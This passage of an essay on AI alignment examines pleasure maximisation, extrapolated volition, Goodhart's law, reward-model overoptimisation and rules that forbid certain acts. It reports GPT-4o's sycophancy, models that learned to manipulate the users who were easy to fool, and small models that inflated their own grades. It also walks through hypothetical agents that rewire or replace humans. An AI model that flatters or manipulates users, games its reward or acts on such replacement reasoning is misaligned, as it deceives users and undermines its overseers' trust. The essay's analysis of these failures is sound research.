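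Martin passes both tests after his operation. He has only one wish, so it can't conflict with any other, and he is entirely satisfied with how things went. Kanwal and Tran also want people's values to have a sound basis in knowledge, and want AI to leave people more capable and protect them from manipulation. These conditions would have to save Martin, and they are harder to define than the other two. Within these limits, the AI's goal includes "objective dimensions of human flourishing" as well as satisfied preferences. That seems sensible, but somebody must then say what flourishing is.

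*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes a bigger change, in which AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as general assistant, and the people affected negotiate those standards. This would handle Martin's case well if the AI were his doctor, because a doctor who rewired a patient to be content would be committing serious misconduct, even if the patient was pleased. But the medical profession has had a long time to work out what doctors may do, and nobody has agreed on standards for an agent that can redesign minds.

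### What we would want if we knew more

A better-informed version of a person seemed the most promising judge of a change, and philosophers such as Richard Brandt and Peter Railton have defined welfare in a similar way. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* illustrates the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this would help Fred more by giving him box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

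Railton saw that we shouldn't always give people what their better-informed selves would want for themselves. Fred would very much like a hint about where the diamond is, but he would have no use for one if he already knew. Railton therefore asked what a person's better-informed self would want for the person as he actually is.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied the idea to all of humanity. The AI would work out what we would wish for if we knew more, thought more quickly, had grown up longer together and were closer to "the people we wished we were". It would follow these wishes only where they agree. It would also extrapolate and interpret them in the way we would wish it to.

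Muehlhauser and Helm find this approach promising. It would allow moral progress, whereas an AI built with eighteenth-century values might have gone on protecting slavery. It might also remove contradictions, since people who notice that two of their wants conflict sometimes give one up.

It also helps Martin, because the AI's goal is what the original Martin would have wanted after thinking about it, and that doesn't change if the AI turns him into someone who wants to lie still. But the AI must start from people as they were before it changed them. If it could choose the starting point, it would have a reason to make everyone want only to lie still, and then conclude correctly that they would go on wanting that after thinking about it.

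Muehlhauser and Helm admit that nobody knows which method of extrapolation to use. People may reach different conclusions depending on what they learn first. A young woman might become wiser through years in a convent or years studying physics, and each version of her might think the other had missed what matters. The philosopher David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody could know very different lives firsthand and compare them, because living one can make it impossible to appreciate another.

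People can disagree even about what counts as information. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that if Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah, their wants might become more similar once someone informs them that neither exists. Johnny and Abir would be unlikely to accept that claim as information.

Muehlhauser and Helm suggest starting with the preferences behind our carefully planned choices. Other choices come from simpler systems in the brain that repeat whatever worked before. If the planning system has consistent preferences, neuroscientists might be able to identify them and ignore those of the simpler systems. That might be right about Mary's cake, but it is a large assumption that people's habits and affections contain nothing they would want to keep.

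Giving people what they want also requires deciding whose wishes to include. Counting only living humans leaves out animals and future generations. If digital minds count too, anyone who can create a billion of them and choose their wishes can change what humanity and its creations want on balance.

The hope that people's wishes would converge has attracted the most criticism. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that people have the detailed moralities of their own cultures, and rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal for AI to discover. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also doesn't assume that ideas of flourishing lead to a single endpoint, and expects many people and systems to pursue different aims. However, *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) argues that the proposal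 needn't require everyone to agree about everything.

That is fair, since the AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. But if they agreed on very little, the AI might prevent a plague and have no instructions about anything else. People might be happy with that, but the AI would not tell them what to do about the islanders' implants.

Agreement wouldn't remove every worry either. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that the proposal still defines what is right entirely by what people would want. If the AI concluded that a wiser humanity would approve of some lies told out of kindness, it would tell those lies. The paper would instead require the AI to be honest whatever people's extrapolated wishes turned out to be.

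We would also struggle to tell if the AI had made a mistake. If it said that our wiser selves would want the bliss loop, our horror would not prove it wrong, because our wiser selves might not share that horror. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes asking people about their values and combining the answers into a target that anyone can inspect. People could then object to the target, although they would be judging it by their current values.

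## Why does a goal that works in ordinary life fail when pursued to the limit?

People whose lives go well tend to feel pleasure, get much of what they want and smile a lot. But an agent that maximises any one of these ends up with something other than a good life, such as a mind that repeats one blissful experience or a man who gets everything he wants because he wants only to lie still. Governments and managers face a milder form of this problem, which economists call Goodhart's law, when they reward people for meeting a numerical target.

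Writing in 1975 about attempts to control the money supply, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) gives the example of universities that judge scientists by how many papers they publish. Scientists respond by publishing more, but many of the papers are preliminary or repeat one another.

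### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise in a measure. Suppose a ministry wants to learn from the happiest people in the country, so it picks those who answered 10 on a survey. Some of them are that happy, but others answered on a good day. If the average answer is 6, half the variation in answers is noise, and both true happiness and the noise follow bell curves, the best guess for the true happiness of someone who answers 10 is 8, which is still above average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as apparently the easiest of the four to deal with, because anyone who knows how noisy a measure is can allow for it.

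Noise does more damage when a few of the errors are enormous. If one brain scanner in a million overstated pleasure a thousandfold, a ministry that studied the top 1% of readings would hardly notice, but an optimiser that looked for the single highest reading among billions would find a faulty scanner. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the frequency of very large errors determines whether pushing a measure too far is merely useless for the true goal or harms it.

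*Extremal* failure happens when the measure reaches values nobody has observed before. The patient whose neurologist turned up his electrodes felt better as the voltage rose, until at 5 volts he became very anxious. A doctor who had seen only low voltages might have expected the improvement to continue. Sometimes the relationship between the measure and the goal changes completely beyond a certain point. Until now, people with a lot of pleasure have got most of it from things like food, company and success, so their pleasure was a fair sign that they had such things. Electrodes break that connection, and no amount of data about people without electrodes would show this.

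*Causal* failure happens when someone changes the measure without changing what it measures. Suppose people who often eat in restaurants are happier, mainly because they have friends to eat with. If a government gives restaurant vouchers to lonely people, they will eat out more often, but they will eat alone. This failure doesn't require pushing the measure to an extreme, since even the first voucher leaves its recipient eating alone.

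*Adversarial* failure requires a second agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill for the money. If a government paid a company for each unhappy person it cheered up, the company would have a reason to make people unhappy first.

### Nine units to spend

Pursuing an incomplete goal can do good for a while and then do harm, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the true value of the islanders' situation is the sum of the square roots of their pleasure, knowledge and friendship. Square roots rise more and more slowly, so a little friendship matters a lot to people who have none and much less to people who have plenty. The islanders have 9 units of resources. They spend 1 on pleasure and 2 each on knowledge and friendship, and leave 4 idle. Then they get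 an agent whose only goal is pleasure.

| Situation | Pleasure | Knowledge | Friendship | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent arrives | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3.83 |
| The agent has used the idle units | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5.06 |
| It has taken half of the rest | 7 | 1 | 1 | 4.65 |
| It has taken everything | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Best possible division | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.20 |

While the agent is using up the idle units, true value for the islanders rises to 5.06, close to the best they could have. After that, the agent can produce more pleasure only by taking units from knowledge and friendship. Pleasure rises from 5 to 9, but true value falls to 3.00, which is lower than before the agent arrived.

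The islanders could easily notice the problem too late. If the agent takes equally from knowledge and friendship, true value stays above its original level until pleasure reaches about 8.6. Islanders who only compared life with how it was before the agent came would therefore see an improvement until nearly the end.

The size of the loss depends on the choice of square roots. If true value were the sum of the three quantities, every way of spending all 9 units would be equally good, so the agent would do no harm. If it were the sum of their natural logarithms, the last small amounts of friendship would matter a great deal. True value would fall from about 3 at the second stage to about −7 when only a hundredth of a unit each of knowledge and friendship remained, and would keep falling without limit as those amounts approached zero.

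### When the loss has no limit

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result about goals that leave out some of what a person cares about. In its model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The human can tell a robot about only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps raising its score on those.

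If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the human left out of the robot's goal must be at its lowest possible level. If one of them were above that level, the robot could trade some of it for more of an attribute in its goal.

That needn't be a disaster, because the lowest possible level may be tolerable. On the island it is zero, so the pleasure-maximising agent can't bring true value below 3.00. The main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be as large as you like. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, under a suitable form of diminishing returns, in which each extra unit of an attribute adds less and less value for the resources it uses. The second is that an attribute missing from the goal can fall far enough to cause such a loss. Friendship,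 for example, could fall below zero if people came to hate one another. Under these conditions, pursuing any incomplete goal for long enough brings the human below any level of value you name, whatever method the robot uses.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends articles and videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but they tell the system to maximise only two of these. Whichever two they choose, total value ends up lower than at the start.

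### How much would a designer have to say?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much information a goal must contain to be safe. It considers goals based only on outcomes and fixed by the designer before the machine learns about its environment.

Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot that moves its joints at random will fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal will do everything it can to achieve it, and will probably leave the world in a state of little value to anyone. They count an outcome as catastrophic if its value is below a threshold between these two results.

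To stay above the threshold on average, the goal must contain at least this many bits of information about what the designer wants:

D / a

Here a is the chance that the machine can bring about a particular outcome chosen in advance, for whichever outcome has the highest chance. D depends on the threshold and on how badly random goals turn out, and it grows roughly with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. Dividing by a allows for safe outcomes that turn out to be impossible. Similarly, if each hotel has a one in a hundred chance of having a room, someone planning a holiday needs a list of about a hundred hotels.

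Suppose the threshold is 0.5, random goals score about 0.01, and a is one in a million. Then D is about 2.3, and the goal needs at least 2.3 million bits, which is less than a typical phone photo. The theorem would be little cause for concern with those numbers, but Marklund and colleagues expect far more extreme ones. In their example of an AI that manages a power grid's software, they guess that fully describing one outcome could take terabytes, and that a safe goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

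The theorem also assumes that a machine that learns the value of one outcome learns nothing about the value of any other. This is false of happiness, since someone who learns that one village enjoys its summer festival can make a good guess about the next village. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to a machine that generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups, which is still very different from how people or language models learn. Yudkowsky's count of possible concepts of a smile has the same weakness.

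Neither of these papers shows that pleasure is only a proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the human cares about things missing from the robot's goal. A hedonist who tells a robot to maximise pleasure has, in his own view, left nothing out, so their theorem doesn't apply to him.

The papers also don't show that anyone will build a machine that pursues a fixed goal without limit. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers often train a system for a limited time and then freeze it before people use it, and they leave open the question of when such systems are safe. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) says that research on Goodhart's law, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, hasn't directly addressed which models would be informative about an outcome as extreme as human extinction.

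### Thumbs up

With chatbots, what people approve of can already differ from what is good for them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company started withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025).

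OpenAI explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder (2025) reports that the company had given too much weight in training to users' immediate thumbs-up ratings. People give a thumbs-up to answers that help them, but also to answers that tell them they are right, and flattery is often easier to produce than help. This is the company's own diagnosis, not the result of a controlled experiment.

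OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is probably a better target, since a user who takes bad advice may regret it later. But someone can be satisfied for years with a chatbot that has talked him out of seeing his friends.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studies the same problem under more controlled conditions. In its experiments, one scoring program stood in for human judges and a second program learned to imitate it. When the researchers trained a language model to score highly with the second program, its scores from the first rose initially and then fell. The paper suggests this could happen if informative answers tend to be long, because the second program may learn to reward length, and the language model will then write longer answers that are no better.

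In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate users into giving good ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. Real users may be harder or easier to fool, but the result suggests that testing a chatbot with a small sample of people could miss the manipulation.

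### Models that grade themselves

The closest thing to a rat's lever in a language model is control over its own reward signal, which AI researchers also call wireheading. The comparison doesn't require the model to feel anything. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small models to do simple sums, judge whether film reviews were positive and summarise news stories. In one version, the model graded its own answer from 0 to 1 and received that grade as its reward. In another, it also graded itself, but its reward came from an independent check.

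When the models set their own reward, they learned to give themselves high grades. One model soon gave its summaries nearly full marks, although their true score was only about 0.05. A model rewarded for its true performance scored about 0.20. The gap between grade and true score reached 0.92 for summaries but was only about 0.20 for film reviews, where the right answer is clearer.

Ordinary overconfidence explains part of the 0.92 gap. Models whose self-assigned grades didn't affect their reward still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, so control over the reward accounts for only about 0.37. One model also kept getting about three-quarters of its sums right while inflating its grades, so a model can cheat and learn at the same time.

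It isn't surprising that a model learns to write down 1 if its reward is whatever number it writes. Africa and Ting prove that no honest strategy can do better, as long as honest work sometimes scores less than full marks. The experiment also showed that ordinary training found this strategy within 500 rounds. The models were small and cheating was very easy, so it is unclear how far the result applies to larger systems.

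Taking the grade out of the model's control removed its incentive to cheat. This is a good fix for anyone who trains a model to write summaries, but it is harder to apply when the goal is human happiness, because the quantity to measure is inside people's heads. An agent that couldn't affect what goes on there couldn't make anyone happier.

### Is pleasure a proxy at all?

Goodhart's law is about measures that stand in for something else, and hedonists deny that pleasure is such a measure. In their view, Muehlhauser and Helm's machine that fills the universe with blissful minds is maximising the target itself.

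An analogy with GDP, a country's yearly output of goods and services, can help people test whether they really agree with him. Suppose a finance minister has always tried to maximise GDP. Someone asks her about an imaginary country where GDP keeps growing while everybody's life gets worse, because people work all night to repair the damage their factories do by day. If she says she would stop maximising GDP there, then GDP was never her basic value. She cared about it because it usually goes with good lives. This holds even if no such country exists, because what she would do in the imaginary case shows what she cares about.

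The same question applies to pleasure. Utilitarians who write about the far future often describe it as full of happy lives, in which people presumably fall in love, learn things and have friends. But getting the most pleasure from a given amount of computing power might mean simulating something quite different. A computer could endlessly repeat the moment when a woman's proposal is accepted, without simulating the years of courtship before it. Friends also take a lot of computation to simulate. If each person needs a mental picture of everyone she knows, a thousand people who all know one another need 999,000 pictures, while a thousand castaways on separate islands who know nobody need none. Someone who would stop maximising pleasure once it led to the castaways or the endless proposal cares about happy lives, and was using pleasure as a proxy for them.

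She might hope the question will never arise, because perhaps nothing can feel pleasure without memories, plans and a continuing life. That could be true, but this answer repeats the minister's reply and makes her values depend on a theory of consciousness that may be wrong.

A committed hedonist would answer that he wouldn't stop. If the endless proposal contains more pleasure than the happy lives, he thinks it is better, because happy lives were only one form that pleasure could take. He can also deny that pleasure is like GDP. Everyone agrees that welfare exists and that GDP can fail to track it, but he thinks there is nothing further that pleasure is supposed to track.

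The answer is consistent, and the analogy can't refute it. But if he accepts this answer, he can't recommend his view by describing lovers and musicians among the stars, because he would trade them all for the endless proposal if it produced slightly more pleasure.

A utilitarian could instead say that pleasure counts only when it is part of something like a human life. That rules out the endless proposal, but she then has to explain why being part of a life makes pleasure valuable, and she will probably appeal to something other than pleasure that is good about lives. She may also have to say that the pleasures of simpler animals don't count.

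### A longer list of values

Anyone who thinks that value includes more than pleasure might try adding the missing things to the goal. Arbital's *Complexity of value* quotes the American philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake, which includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation.

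Arbital argues that we can't shorten the list of things we value by treating some as means to others. A little more freedom often makes a person a little happier, so a weak agent that cares only about happiness may provide some. A powerful agent has more effective methods, such as setting the person's brain to maximum happiness, so it has no reason to provide freedom.

A longer list does help. If the agent on the island maximises the sum of the square roots of pleasure and knowledge, it will end up with 4.5 units of each and a true value of 4.24, which is better than before it arrived. But friendship still falls to zero. How much this matters depends on what is missing. Arbital claims that value is "fragile", so that an AI with 95% of the correct definition might achieve none of the value. If the definition left out the need for somebody to be conscious to enjoy a good life, the AI could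 produce a universe of beautiful friendships that nobody experiences. This shows that one omission could be disastrous, but not that most would be.

A list also needs weights. Heylighen considers someone who chooses between products using 24 criteria. She would have to score each product on something as vague as elegance, then decide whether safety matters three times as much as sustainability or only one and a half times. The criteria may also interact, in which case adding up the scores would be wrong. She would have to consider how the criteria in each of the 276 possible pairs might interact.

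Heylighen doesn't conclude that powerful AI will destroy us. He thinks language models pick up human values from what people write, without anyone having to list them. He also argues that a runaway optimiser is impossible, because no physical machine could calculate a realistic score for every possible outcome. This argument is stronger against a machine that tries to compute everything humans value than against one with a crude goal, because counting smiles takes much less calculation than weighing up a human life. But even a crude optimiser would have to search through an enormous number of plans, so it might well miss the best one.

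If the agent had to provide everything on Frankena's list, it couldn't just give the islanders implants and leave them lying on the beach. It would also have to see to their friendships and adventures. But the list does much less to prevent the agent from replacing the islanders. Frankena's items describe what makes lives good, not how many lives there should be, so an agent that adds up scores across individuals will look for the being that needs the fewest resources to do well on every item. These replacements would have richer lives than the minds in hedonium, but the original islanders would still be gone.

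### Uncertainty about the goal

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that machines should pursue what people want while remaining unsure what that is. They would have to learn it from what people say and do. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which Russell co-wrote, describes this approach mathematically. The paper contrasts machines with human employees, who have desires of their own. It attributes any difference between a machine's goals and ours entirely to the machine's lack of information about what we want, since we could program in the right goal if we could spell it out.

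Uncertainty about what people want gives a machine a reason to ask before it acts. Suppose it assigns a 70% probability to the islanders welcoming the implants, which would be worth 10 to them, and a 30% probability to their hating them, which would be worth −20. If it installs the implants immediately, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it asks first and goes ahead only when they agree, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. So it should ask unless asking would itself reduce the expected value by more than 6.

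But once the machine is 99% sure that the islanders would welcome the implants, asking them raises the expected value only from 9.7 to 9.9. A nearly certain machine has little reason to ask, even if it is wrong. It could also become certain for a bad reason, such as by studying people who already have implants and are delighted with them. Uncertainty therefore protects people from rewiring only while the machine keeps learning from people it hasn't changed. The same condition applied to idealised preferences.

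Mass production is harder, because the machine might be uncertain about ethics as well as about what the islanders want. In the earlier example, 1,000 units of resources could support human lives with a total welfare of 6,000 or stripped-down minds with a total of 100,000. Suppose the machine assigns a 10% probability to the total rule and 90% to the view that only existing people count. Replacing the humans gains 94,000 under the total rule and loses 6,000 under the other view. If the machine can compare the two scores, the expected gain is 0.1 × 94,000 − 0.9 × 6,000 = 4,000, so it will replace the humans.

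The numbers are so large that even a small chance that the total rule is right can decide the matter. The humans would be safe if the machine asked them and treated their refusal as final, but their safety would then come from having a veto rather than from the machine's uncertainty.

### Limited optimisation

Almost every failure in this section gets worse as the agent pushes harder, so another fix is to make it stop early. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, a machine pursuing a goal that contains very little information can still do better than an ignorant machine if it pursues the goal gently enough. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Developers already do something similar when they end training early or penalise a language model for moving too far from the version they started with.

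Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study an agent that must not change anything its goal leaves out. On the island, such an agent would use the idle units and stop at a true value of 5.06. The islanders could do better by revising the goal after each step. They could first tell the agent to divide resources between pleasure and knowledge while leaving friendship alone. This would give 3.5 units to pleasure, 3.5 to knowledge and 2 to friendship, for a true value of 5.16. Dividing resources between pleasure and friendship next, while leaving knowledge alone, would raise the true value to 5.19. Further rounds would bring it closer to the maximum of 5.20.

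This is an attractive way to use a powerful agent, but its requirements are hard to guarantee. The islanders must notice what they are short of. The agent must act slowly enough for them to keep up, leave them able to change its goal, and recognise which resources are idle. For example, a field that looks unused to an agent whose goal is pleasure may be where the islanders bury their dead.

A limit might work rather well for rewiring. An agent that could raise people's moods only a little above today's range would be doing roughly what doctors do when they treat depression, and it could stop if people started to neglect their families. The limit has to apply to the total change, because a thousand small increases could take people as far as one large one.

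Mass-producing happy minds can look harmless at each step, because adding one more mind that uses few resources hurts nobody noticeably. If owners can copy minds cheaply, limiting each agent won't prevent a population explosion unless the number of agents is also limited. Everyone would have to accept the same limits, although anyone who broke them might gain a great deal. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting what an AI can do also limits how much good it can do, so even people with good motives would be tempted to loosen the restrictions.

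### Fixed prohibitions

Designers could forbid certain acts even when they would serve the goal, instead of trying to improve the goal itself. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, suggests that AI researchers might find this simpler, and borrows the philosopher J. L. Mackie's description of constraints as devices for countering specific evils. She argues that a machine trained by reward reasons much like a hedonistic utilitarian, since both follow a signal that stands for the good and choose whatever leads to the most of it. The resemblance is only partial, because a utilitarian counts everyone's pleasure while the machine maximises its own reward, and nobody has shown that a machine feels anything when it receives reward.

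A rule against altering anyone's brain without consent would stop Bostrom's AI from implanting its electrodes. The AI might then turn to something the rule doesn't cover, such as an entertainment so absorbing that people forget to eat. The designers could forbid that too. Marklund and colleagues accept that people can usually fix a failure once they have identified it, but think there are too many possible failures to identify them all in advance.

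This difficulty is less serious for broad rules about actions than for lists of bad outcomes. "Don't do anything to people that they haven't agreed to" covers both the entertainment and the electrodes, even if nobody had thought of either. Marklund and colleagues' theorem is about goals that score only outcomes, so it doesn't apply to a machine whose rules forbid actions directly. But broad rules can also do harm. A doctor sometimes has to operate on an unconscious patient who can't agree to anything, and an AI that followed the rule strictly would let the patient die.

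A rule against killing would protect the islanders from being killed and replaced, but the agent could still use every spare resource on new minds, or persuade the islanders not to have children and wait for them to die out. To prevent that, the designers would need a further rule against creating minds without permission. They would then have to decide who gives permission once the new minds can vote. They would also have to decide what counts as a mind, which nobody can do with much confidence for computer programs.

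Utilitarians can support such rules as safeguards, as they do everyday moral rules, but they can less easily treat them as absolute. If they stick to a rule when breaking it would do more good, critics accuse them of "rule worship". A strict maximiser would break the rule as soon as it was confident that replacing the islanders would raise total welfare, so the rule protects the islanders only if it takes priority over total welfare.
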